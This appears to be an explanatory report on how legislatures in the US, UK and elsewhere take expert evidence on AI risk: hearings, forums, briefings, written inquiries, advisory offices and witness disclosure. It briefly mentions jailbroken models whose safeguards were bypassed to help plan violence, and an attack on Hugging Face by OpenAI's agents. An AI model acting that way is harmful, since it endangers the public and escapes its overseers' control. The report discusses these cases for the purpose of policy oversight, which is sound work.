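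Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked, answered "I don't think it's going to kill us", but added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research. Mark Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security.

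Crane's question was good, but he put it to the whole panel, so any guest could avoid it by keeping quiet. Atkinson made his view clear but didn't say whether he thought the risk was one in ten or one in a million, or over what period. A member at a round table doesn't have to stop after five minutes, so Crane could have asked each guest in turn for a yes or no with one reason. He could then have asked Atkinson what the safety research was for, if he didn't expect AI to kill people on that scale. Atkinson may well have had a good answer, such as that the research addressed smaller risks or that there was a small chance he was wrong.

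### Company briefings and classified briefings

Companies brief Congress regularly. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on their new models' hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that OpenAI held several other briefings for House and Senate committees the same week. The Homeland Security Committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, had also been hosting private round tables with technology executives, which he said helped make sure Congress was "asking the right questions".

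Legislatures have good reasons to hold some of these meetings in private. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. If staff asked at a televised hearing which kinds of power station or hospital are vulnerable, criminals would hear the answer too.

A company that briefs staff alone chooses what to show them, and nobody else in the room knows enough to object. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee separately, so neither could comment on the other's account. Staff can partly address this by asking an independent evaluator to attend, or by asking both companies the same questions and comparing the answers.

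A demonstration needs the same care. At another briefing that spring, committee members saw how jailbroken models, whose safeguards have been bypassed, could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger found it "very scary" and called for guardrails. Representative Andy Ogles said that most of what he saw was "readily off the shelf and easy to access". The members learned what present systems can do, but to judge how much the risk had increased, they would also have needed to know how often such attempts fail and whether an ordinary internet search gives the same help.

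Government officials give classified briefings too. In summer 2023, before the Insight Forums began, senators had three educational sessions on AI. The third was the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate, and Pentagon officials used it to discuss American and Chinese uses of the technology. Elkind reports in *Senators leave classified AI briefing confident but wary of ‘existential’ threat* that Schumer called it "eye-opening" and that most senators left confident about the country's position. Neither voters nor most AI researchers, who lack security clearance, could judge whether that confidence was justified. A committee should therefore use classified sessions for details that would be dangerous to publish, and ask for an unclassified summary that outside experts can criticise.

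### Sanders's briefing of September 2026

Sanders organised his briefing by sending fellow senators a "Dear Colleague" letter, so he did not need a committee chair's consent, as he would have for a hearing. This mattered in September 2026, when Common Dreams reported a complaint from Paul Williams, who runs the Center for Public Enterprise, that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

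The briefing took place at the Capitol on 16 September and was scheduled for 4 to 5 p.m. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, named the three experts as Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for curbs on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. If the experts had split the hour equally and no legislator had spoken, each would have had 20 minutes, nearly three times as long as a guest at the eighth Insight Forum.

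Sanders had invited senators from both parties. HuffPost Greece (2026), citing NBC News, reported that House members also came, but that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there. Tegmark told Fox News Digital afterwards that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, described the briefing as bipartisan, but with one Republican senator present it was only weakly so. Common Dreams had announced the event as a "hearing", but nobody took minutes or testified under oath.

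The most widely reported remark from that day was Hinton's "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". NBC News published its report on 17 September, and other outlets soon repeated the remark but disagreed about where he had said it and what he meant. NDTV Profit (2026) placed it inside the closed briefing, while HuffPost Greece said he made it to reporters afterwards. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* and the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* gave further versions.

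| Outlet | To whom Hinton said it | What the year refers to |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Legislators, in the briefing | The time they have to act |
| Mint | Legislators | The time people have to control AI |
| HuffPost Greece | Reporters, after the briefing | The time Congress has to pass safeguards |
| Cumhuriyet | Unclear | The time to act in one sentence, but apparently the time until superintelligence in another |

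Cumhuriyet's second version joins two of Hinton's remarks. He had said that many researchers now expect superintelligence in "only a few years". The newspaper ran "maybe a year" straight on from this, which made it sound as if he expected superintelligence within about a year. In the other versions, he could consistently believe that superintelligence is several years away and that Congress has only one year to prepare, since writing and enforcing a law takes time. Mint changed his remark about superintelligence into one about AGI.

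No transcript of the briefing exists to settle which version is right, and the more detailed articles are not necessarily more accurate. HuffPost Greece was the most explicit about the setting, but it also claimed that Hinton had asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which only a senator can do.

The difference affects how the remark can be used. If Hinton was answering a legislator in the room, the others heard him and could ask what he expected to happen after a year, but if he was talking to reporters, the senators may have heard no deadline. If September 2027 arrives without superintelligence, someone who had read only Cumhuriyet's combined quotation would conclude that Hinton's forecast had failed. Someone who had read NDTV Profit would have no simple way to test it, because the deadline might have passed without anything visible happening.

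The senators also lost a useful record of Cotra's evidence. She could describe an attack that had already happened, and they could check her account against logs and other investigations. But NDTV Profit and HuffPost Greece quoted Hinton at length and reported nothing she said. Two weeks later, Painter described the same attack at Hawley's public hearing, and anyone can now quote his figures.

Organisers could avoid most of these problems with little effort. They can ask each expert for a one-page note of their main claims, including any dates, probabilities and conditions. Hinton, for example, would have needed only one sentence to say what he thought would happen in a year. Organisers can let the expert correct the note before sending it to people who missed the meeting, and can publish it if the expert agrees.

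### Briefings by advocacy groups

Campaigners also ask legislators for meetings. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, says it has briefed more than 140 lawmakers. Such groups can be useful sources on what legislators know about AI and which arguments hold their attention. But the number of meetings doesn't show how many legislators changed their minds, and a group that wants more support has reason to describe its meetings as a success. Legislators who agree to meet may also be more interested in AI than those who decline.

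Experts who brief legislators may also be campaigning for particular rules. On the day before Sanders's briefing, Tegmark's institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington for nearly 300 people. Sanders spoke there and announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Tegmark was campaigning for particular rules, so The Next Web's description of the three experts as having no direct stake in how Congress wrote the rules is fair only with regard to company profits. Legislators should know about his campaigning for the same reason they should know who employs a company witness. It doesn't make his arguments wrong, and legislators can ask him for the best objection to his own proposal.

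Private influence is perhaps greatest once a bill has been drafted. Semafor reported that in September 2026, AI companies and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff feedback on an unreleased draft of a Senate bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Such feedback can catch technical mistakes early, but experts who haven't seen the draft can't point out its loopholes, even if they testify at a public hearing on the general subject. Staff who consult privately could record whom they spoke to and what changes each person requested, and give that record to the committee before it votes.

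### Choosing between the formats

The speaking times in this table exclude anything legislators say. The hearing has five witnesses, each with a five-minute statement, and an hour of questions. The forum has 17 guests in two hours, and the briefing has three experts in one hour.

| | Hearing | Closed forum | Private briefing | Written inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Record** | Video, written testimony and an official transcript | Written statements if the hosts ask for them, usually no transcript | Usually none, unless the organisers write a note | Submissions, which the committee normally publishes |
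| **Duty of truth** | Perjury if under oath, and often a law against false statements | No oath, and false-statement laws may not apply | No oath, but false-statement laws may apply in a committee's investigation | Depends on the legislature and the inquiry |
| **Time per expert** | 17 minutes | 7 minutes | 20 minutes | No speaking limit, though there may be a word limit |
| **Candour** | Witnesses know that voters, employers and lawyers can watch | Competitors and many staff are listening, and remarks may leak | Probably highest in a small group that trusts each other | Authors can choose every word, and so can their lawyers |
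| **Who may ask** | Committee members, and sometimes staff | Whoever the hosts allow | Anyone in the room, if the organisers leave time | The committee sets the questions, and may follow up in writing |

A hearing is best when the committee needs an answer it can hold someone to, such as a company's promise to report break-ins. A closed forum is better for finding out where many interested groups disagree before anyone drafts a bill. If the hosts also want to learn why the groups disagree, they need to invite fewer guests.

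Private briefings suit legislators who are new to the subject and would rather not ask basic questions in public. They also suit sensitive security details and early doubts that an expert isn't ready to defend publicly. A committee shouldn't base a law on a claim it has heard only in private, because opponents of the law can't examine it. If the claim is important, the committee can ask the expert to repeat it at a hearing, or to submit it in writing if it depends on data and long calculations.

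## Collecting written evidence and using advisory offices

A committee can take evidence from far more people in writing than in person, and contributors have weeks rather than minutes to make their case. But a full inquiry can take more than a year, and AI changes a great deal in that time.

### The steps of a written inquiry

The committee first publishes terms of reference, the list of questions it wants answered. It then issues a call for evidence, an open invitation to send written submissions by a deadline. The questions largely determine what the submissions cover, so a committee that asks only whether privacy law is adequate will probably learn little about loss of control.

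Staff read the submissions, and the committee decides which to publish. In the UK, parliamentary privilege protects authors from being sued over evidence a committee has accepted, which may encourage critics of large companies to make submissions.

The committee then chooses people to question in public. A good submission can lead to an invitation. Sarah Kiden, who wrote *RAi UK Submission in response to the Call for Evidence* (2025) with Yazdanpanah and six others, later gave oral evidence based on it. Committees can also invite people who sent nothing, and may appoint a specialist adviser to help them judge technical claims.

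Finally, staff draft a report, members amend and agree on it, and the government replies. The UK government normally has two months to respond but doesn't have to accept any recommendation. The House of Lords inquiry into large language models followed the same steps in 2023 and 2024.

### The UK inquiry into AI and human rights

In July 2025, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to 12 members from both Houses, began investigating whether existing law protected human rights from the effects of AI. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), a summary of one nonprofit's submission, gives the dates of the call for evidence.

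| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Call for evidence opens |
| 5 September 2025 | Call closes |
| 25 February 2026 | Last oral evidence session |
| 14 September 2026 | Committee publishes its report |
| 14 November 2026 | Government's deadline to respond |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) records over 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and informatics at the University of Birmingham, was the committee's special adviser.

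Witnesses in autumn 2025 included campaigners from Amnesty International UK and Big Brother Watch. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry page, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, lists those who followed in January and February. They included three regulators, staff from Google, Meta and Microsoft, and a researcher from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI. Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic is on that list. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, appeared last, so members could put the earlier witnesses' evidence to him.

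The Joint Committee on Human Rights dealt with extreme risks most directly on 17 December 2025, when it questioned Yampolskiy and Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School researcher who studies AI and work. In the uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Lord Murray asks both men what they expect over the next ten years and how certain they are.

Yampolskiy said prediction markets pointed to human-level AI between 2027 and 2030. He then described superintelligence arriving soon afterwards and unprecedented unemployment, and said there was "probably a 90% chance of that happening within that timeframe". The 90% could refer to human-level AI alone or to the whole sequence, and Murray didn't ask which he meant.

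Mollick declined to give a probability for destructive superintelligence because he had no way of measuring it. He also gave the committee a reason to distrust confident forecasts. In 2022, he said, the best forecasters put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and insiders put it at 8%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

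Sir Desmond Swayne then asked Yampolskiy and Mollick how concerned they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven. Mollick was sceptical that anyone would develop it, but he said four or five because so much was at stake if he was wrong. His answer combined how likely he thought the danger was with how bad it would be. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably give the same rating as someone who put it at 20%, so a committee can't turn these ratings into probabilities. Yampolskiy later said their average concern was "around eight", a rating neither of them had given.

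### The committee's conclusions on advanced AI

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations in the report. The most far-reaching was to prohibit the development of very powerful AI, such as AGI and superintelligence, that may be able to evade effective human control. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee wanted a public consultation to settle exactly what the law would prohibit. It also wanted to require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute for testing. The institute, a government body, currently relies on companies' cooperation.

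Neither the report's summary nor the committee's press release, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), mentions AGI or superintelligence. The press release gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of biometric data as examples of what to ban. A legislator who read only the summary and press release would miss the recommendation that matters most for catastrophic risk.

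Yampolskiy had asked the committee to recommend a very similar ban. That doesn't show he persuaded anyone, because at least one member, Alex Sobel, had reached a similar view. Sobel chaired the committee when it reported and was also sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it, and that the government called it the wrong approach. Sobel's campaign is a reason to look closely at the committee's evidence for a ban, which readers can do in the published submissions and transcripts.

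Written submissions also show where the committee disagreed with its witnesses. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said the challenges AI poses to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", but the committee concluded that existing law was not fit for purpose. Readers can compare that conclusion with the regulator's full argument.

The inquiry produced a detailed public record, but the government missed the deadline and replied later in November. It did not commit to an AI bill, a new regulator or legal powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

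That same month the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. It had heard former AI company employees describe commercial pressures and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns. It also found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wanted ministers to decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from the AI Security Institute.

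### What a slow inquiry loses

A submission sent to the Joint Committee on the last day was just over a year old when the report came out. AI can change a lot in less time than that. Mollick's evidence described an OpenAI study in which experts compared AI's work with that of experienced professionals. In summer 2025, the experts preferred the best model's work about 48% of the time. By mid-December, he said, a new model had passed 70%.

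More than six months also passed between the last oral session and the report, and during that time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the committee mentioned the attack, but the committee had finished taking evidence and held no public session with the people who investigated the attack. The committee concedes in the report that "no report can keep pace" with the change AI is causing.

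Some evidence goes out of date much more slowly. For example, the committee found that British law puts most of the responsibility on organisations that use AI rather than on those that build it, and a better model doesn't change that. The extra time also lets people check each other's claims and allows contributions from small organisations that would never be invited to a closed forum.

A committee studying advanced AI could keep most of these benefits and reduce the problems caused by delay by reopening its call for evidence for two weeks before it agrees the report. It could ask only what had changed since the first deadline and invite one or two witnesses back. It could also ask every author to date their claims about what AI can do, so that readers know which to check first.

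### The Office of Technology Assessment

Some legislatures have set up permanent offices that gather expertise between inquiries. The best known was the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it and decided which studies to approve.

For each major study, OTA's staff assembled an advisory panel of perhaps a dozen or two outsiders, including academics, company employees and representatives of affected groups. The panel helped define the questions and criticised drafts, but it did not write the report or have to agree with it. Staff also sent drafts to many other reviewers. An industry representative could therefore point out a mistake but could not veto a finding. The finished reports usually set out several policy options and their likely consequences, and left the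 choice to Congress.

A full study often took one to two years. Critics complained that reports arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and some conservatives thought OTA was biased against their policies, particularly after it criticised President Reagan's missile defence plans. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending. OTA cost a little over $20 million a year and had few voters to defend it, so Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The law that created OTA is still in force, and Congress could revive the office by funding it.

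### The offices that exist now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, took over part of this work in 2002 and expanded it in 2019. Its analysts choose outside experts for their knowledge of the subject and try to include a range of views. They interview these experts or sometimes bring them together at a meeting the National Academies help organise. They often ask some of the experts to review a draft.

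In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a technology assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects. Its analysts used published research and interviews to identify risks such as unsafe systems and weak cybersecurity. They found it hard to make definitive statements because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose key technical information. GAO has strong legal rights to see federal agencies' records, but it generally can't demand a private company's test results, so a committee that needs them may have to issue a subpoena.

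The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes much shorter briefings, often about four pages long. In early 2025 it published a pair on AI in mental healthcare. For briefings like these, staff review the research, interview people from universities, industry, government and charities, and send a draft to outside reviewers. POST lists the contributors at the end and marks those who also reviewed the text, so readers can see whether a company with a product to sell was involved. But the staff choose whom to approach, and a short briefing leaves little room to explain why contributors disagreed.

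At the European Parliament, members of the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) choose which topics to study, and the panel's staff commission many of the studies from outside researchers. This gives a small office access to specialists it could not employ, but each study depends heavily on which team wins the contract. Members can reduce that problem by asking a second team to criticise the draft.

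### The International AI Safety Report 2026

Legislators can also use an assessment written for a wider audience, such as the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the content. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It does not recommend particular laws.

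The report gives no probability of catastrophe of its own. It describes how loss of control could happen and says that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. A legislator can therefore cite it to show that many experts take the risk seriously, but not to support a probability such as 5% or 50%.

Witnesses already use the International AI Safety Report to press governments. According to a UK Parliament transcript, one told the Joint Committee in October 2025 that ministers had no plans to address the full range of risks in "their own International AI Safety Report". The witness meant the previous edition, which the UK government had supported. Committees can also use the report by asking witnesses which of its findings they reject and why. When question periods are short, this takes less time than asking for a general account of AI risk.

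Like a written inquiry, the report can fall behind events. Its second edition, published five months before the attack on Hugging Face, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. The attack doesn't prove that judgement wrong, since people regained control, but a committee should ask whether Bengio's team would still word it the same way. The team published two shorter updates in autumn 2025 to cover rapid changes between editions.

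A committee should also avoid counting the same view twice. Bengio chairs the report, founded LawZero and has testified to the US Senate. His team drew on many people who disagree with him, so the report is much more than his personal opinion, but it isn't entirely independent confirmation of his or his colleagues' testimony.

### Probability estimates from advisory offices

None of these offices appears to have published a structured elicitation of experts' probabilities on AI. They have mostly described risks and policy options in words. The closest precedent may be POST's 2020 survey, in which more than 1,100 experts described their concerns about the effects of COVID-19. POST grouped the concerns by subject and did not ask for probabilities.

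That survey suggests that a parliamentary office can reach many experts quickly. The office could then ask a smaller group for probabilities and their reasons, and repeat the exercise every six months. Members could see whether an event like the Hugging Face attack had changed anyone's mind. Publishing the numbers carries some political risk, because a high number could look like support for a ban and a low one like support for the industry. An office with a cross-party board could reduce that risk by having the board approve the questions before anyone sees the answers.

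## Choosing who is heard

Somebody decides whose evidence a legislature takes most seriously, whether it hears from experts in public, in private or in writing. In the US Congress that person is usually a committee chair. The choice affects which facts and objections the members hear.

### Who makes the choice

Committee staff draw up a list of possible witnesses and often interview them, and the chair then sends the invitations. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide for Senate offices, notes that committees generally try to include a range of views but may invite only witnesses who share one view. A chair could therefore invite only people who think AI risk is negligible, or only people who think it is enormous.

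In both chambers, a majority of a committee's minority-party members can demand at least one day of testimony from their own witnesses if they ask before the hearing ends. Only the Senate Appropriations Committee is exempt. Members rarely use this right because chairs normally agree, after negotiation, to invite some of the minority's witnesses.

The majority keeps much of its control over a hearing even when the minority uses its right under House rules to call witnesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), the chair sets the date, decides whether to put the witnesses under oath and can rule testimony irrelevant. In June 2005, Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee used this right to call critics of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law. The chair, James Sensenbrenner, thought the witnesses had strayed from the subject and ended the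 hearing while Democrats still wanted to speak.

The rule also applies only when a committee is already holding a hearing on the subject. House Democrats who wanted AI executives to testify in August 2026 could not use it because the majority had not scheduled a hearing. A witness whom the minority invites can refuse to come, and the committee doesn't have to subpoena them.

Some committees go further than the chambers require. The Senate Finance Committee lets every member choose witnesses and tells staff to aim for a balance of views early in the hearings. The House Oversight Committee's *119th Committee Rules* (2025) require that members receive a memo beforehand with each witness's name, title, background and reason for appearing. "Investigated the attack on Hugging Face for six days" would be a better reason than "AI expert" because it helps members decide what to ask.

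The whole UK House of Commons elects most select committee chairs by secret ballot, and the parties divide the posts roughly in proportion to their seats, so an opposition MP often leads an inquiry. Committee members choose witnesses, usually by consensus and from staff suggestions. The minority has no separate right to call witnesses, so a determined majority could exclude a critic from the oral sessions, although the critic could still submit written evidence.

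Party leaders sometimes choose the experts themselves. Schumer and his three co-hosts picked the guests for the Insight Forums, and no rule gave other senators a say.

### Research on congressional witnesses

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, sorted into 18 types by employer or organisation. A quarter were federal officials, 17% came from business, 8% from universities and think tanks, and 2% from labour unions. Committees now hear about a fifth as many witnesses as at the peak in the late 1970s, so each place has become more valuable.

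The three political scientists also studied who supplies analytical information, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could prove wrong. In House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they counted words that tend to accompany such claims. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while private citizens and religious organisations used the lowest. In testimony of average length, 1,923 words, officials used about 32 more of them than citizens did. That is a small difference, and a word count can't distinguish a good argument from a bad one that uses the same vocabulary.

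Ban and colleagues found that committees with no particular bill before them gave a larger share of places to researchers, officials and corporations. Committees considering a bill invited more witnesses in total and gave a larger share of places to unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues think chairs want to learn about a subject before they commit themselves, and afterwards want to know who will support or oppose the bill. That is plausible, but they infer the chairs' motives from the invitations. Interest groups may also push harder for a place once they can read a bill that would affect them.

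Politics also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by two. A chair who distrusts the administration apparently looks for expertise elsewhere. Ban, Park and You argue more broadly in *Hearings on the Hill* that partisan competition gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to control what legislators hear.

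In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised its committees. The share of researchers among witnesses then fell by at least 24% at the two House committees that had relied on the office most, compared with other committees. Ban and colleagues suggest that the office's staff had helped these committees find good scientists. This explanation makes sense, because staff who don't know a technical field will tend to invite people they have already heard of, who in AI are often the heads of companies. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the estimate depends on just two committees and Congress cut committee staff at the same time.

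### Who spoke at the Insight Forums

About 60% of the guests at the first forum were well-known figures from technology companies, by Miller's count. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended the fourth, was unhappy with that balance but thought later forums were better. Across the first six forums, 44 of the 108 guests came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks), and 14 from universities.

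Compared with ordinary hearings, the forums' hosts favoured both industry and unions. Very few federal officials spoke at the forums, so the fairest comparison leaves officials and congressional witnesses out of the hearing figures from Ban and colleagues. Business then supplied about 26% of hearing witnesses, compared with 41% of the guests at the first six forums. Unions had 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums, or 10%, compared with 3.5% of hearing witnesses, but eight of those 13 attended just two forums, on jobs and on copyright.

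A series of forums can therefore look balanced overall while individual meetings are lopsided. The ninth forum, on national security, had 21 guests. Two came from civil-liberties groups and one from a union, while most of the others worked for technology companies, defence firms or security think tanks. When industry guests asked the government to "make big bets on AI", the union president, Matthew Biggs, objected that these bets were billions of dollars of taxpayers' money and needed strict oversight. Senators shouldn't have to rely on a union president to question military technology, even if one dissenter can make a difference.

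The eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, had a better mix.

| Type | Guests |
|---|---|
| Companies that build AI models or robots | Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Aleksander Mądry (OpenAI), Robert Playter (Boston Dynamics) |
| Voice security company | Vijay Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop) |
| Investors | Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz), Andrew Ng (AI Fund) |
| University researchers | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Renée Cummings (Virginia), Alexander Titus (Southern California) |
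| Biosecurity consultancy | Rocco Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific) |
| AI safety nonprofit | Malo Bourgon (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) |
| Policy research | Huey-Meei Chang (Georgetown), Janet Haven (Data & Society), Hodan Omaar (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) |
| Union body | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO Technology Institute) |
| Youth technology group | Okezue Bell (Fidutam) |

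Six of the 17 guests worked for technology companies or invested in them. The two investors, Casado and Ng, were among the guests best known for doubting catastrophic risk. A university sceptic would have been easier to believe, and the hosts knew at least one, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who had told the fourth forum that some AI products don't work at all. Nobody at the eighth forum came from a law school or a forecasting organisation.

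The U.S. Senate published statements from 15 of the guests, but none from Ballantyne or Chang. Chang was the only guest who specialized in Chinese science, and the public can't read her view on Schumer's question about whether other countries would slow down if the United States did.

### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) grouped short passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes. She found three ideas that company witnesses repeatedly put forward and senators often repeated: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are defending American values.

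Her best example concerns the benefits of AI. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but added that current systems couldn't do this yet. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

Other examples are weaker. Leach argues that senators adopted the idea of inevitability from industry. As evidence, Leach quotes William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA, who said the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony, and many people already talked about technology in this way.

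Her claim that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" also depends on how one counts. She gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, ten of them from industry. Of the 21 people named in the appendix, she labels eight (38%) as technology industry only, and three of those eight ran small companies working on deepfakes or synthetic voices. Another five (Gary Marcus, Bengio, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and William Saunders) have a mixed or past connection to the industry, and including them brings the total to 13 (62%). But all five have publicly criticised how companies develop AI, so counting them as representatives of the industry would be misleading.

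Leach coded the testimony alone, so her coding can't be compared with a second reader's. She was also looking for ideas that serve the industry, and she treats much of what companies promise as hype. None of her three themes covers catastrophic risk, although Bengio described loss of control at the second hearing. Her study is good evidence that senators can drop a witness's caveats, but it doesn't establish how much of what they believe came from companies.

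### The expertise a panel on catastrophe needs

No single profession can say how likely an AI catastrophe is. People who build models know what their systems did in tests and what the company plans to train next. They are less reliable judges of whether their own safeguards are good enough, so a committee also needs outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. These evaluators depend on the company for access, so members should ask them what the company refused to show.

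Sceptical researchers disagree with the warnings for different reasons. Some doubt that AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity. Others expect very powerful AI but think engineers will keep it under control. A third group, including many who share Leach's outlook, thinks that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination and pollution today. This is a claim about priorities, and a person can hold it while thinking catastrophe fairly likely. A committee that wants a witness who is sceptical about the probability of catastrophe should therefore check that the person has a view on it.

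Biosecurity specialists, unlike most computer scientists, know which laboratory steps beginners usually fail at, so they can judge whether a chatbot's advice would really help someone make a dangerous virus. A superforecaster, a generalist with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, may know less about AI than anyone else on the panel but has practice in restating a vague fear as an event that could happen by a given date and in noticing overconfidence. Lawyers can explain what existing law already covers, as Paul Ohm did at Hawley's hearing, which keeps members from writing a bill to create powers the government already has.

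### Financial stakes and disclosure

Nearly everyone who knows much about advanced AI has some stake in what legislators do about it. Company staff earn salaries and often own shares. Investors may own parts of dozens of companies that a strict law would make less valuable. Advocacy groups that work on catastrophic risk would struggle to raise money from donors if legislators concluded that the risk was tiny. Former employees may still hold shares, have a grievance, or run an organisation that benefits from attention.

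Financial interest can lead a company to play down the danger, but it can also lead a company to stress it, because warnings make its product sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Guests at the eighth forum discussed the suspicion that companies give warnings for this reason, and several told Miller that those present quickly rejected it. That is weak evidence, since the group included OpenAI and Anthropic and so wasn't neutral. A committee therefore can't simply adjust every company witness's estimate upwards, and has to examine the reasons behind each one.

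The House requires some disclosure from witnesses who don't work for a government. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out what they must file with their written testimony:

- a curriculum vitae;
- any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject and that they or an organisation they represent received in the past 36 months;
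- any role as a director, officer, adviser or similar for an organisation with an interest in the subject.

The committee should publish these at least 24 hours before the witness appears, and must do so within a day afterwards.

The House disclosure rule does not cover the financial interests that matter most for AI. A professor with a $300,000 federal grant for AI research, $200,000 worth of shares in an AI company and a $100,000 research gift from the same company would have to disclose only the grant. The rule doesn't always work well even for foreign money, its main focus. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, examined forms from three House committees and concluded that the rule does not reveal every potential foreign conflict. The Senate has no equivalent rule that applies to all its committees, and neither chamber's rules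 cover private briefings.

A committee can fix much of this with a one-page form of its own. It could ask witnesses to list any shares they hold in AI companies, and any pay, grants or gifts they have received in the past three years from AI companies, those companies' investors or groups that campaign on AI. Witnesses could give ranges instead of exact amounts. They could also state whether they have campaigned for or against a bill on the subject. Members should get the answers early enough to prepare questions about them before the hearing.

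### Protecting insiders who testify

Current and former employees can reveal information that disclosure forms don't cover, but they risk more than other witnesses. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, even though he could have lost shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after a public outcry.

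American law protects such people unevenly. Threatening a witness to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime, but no general federal law stops a private employer from quietly ending a witness's career. California protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, though it isn't obvious that a congressional committee counts as a federal authority. Senator Chuck Grassley's 2025 AI whistleblower bill would explicitly cover reports to Congress. The UK goes further, since punishing someone for evidence given to a parliamentary committee is both a contempt of Parliament and a crime under an 1892 law.

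Committees can reduce the risk to insiders who speak. Staff can interview an insider confidentially and then ask the company for the relevant documents, so the insider may not have to testify. If public testimony is necessary, the committee can subpoena even a willing witness, because a company will find it much harder to sue over a confidentiality agreement when the law compelled the person to speak. Insiders can still be wrong, so staff should look for a document or a colleague who can confirm the account.

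### Whether to invite people with a stake

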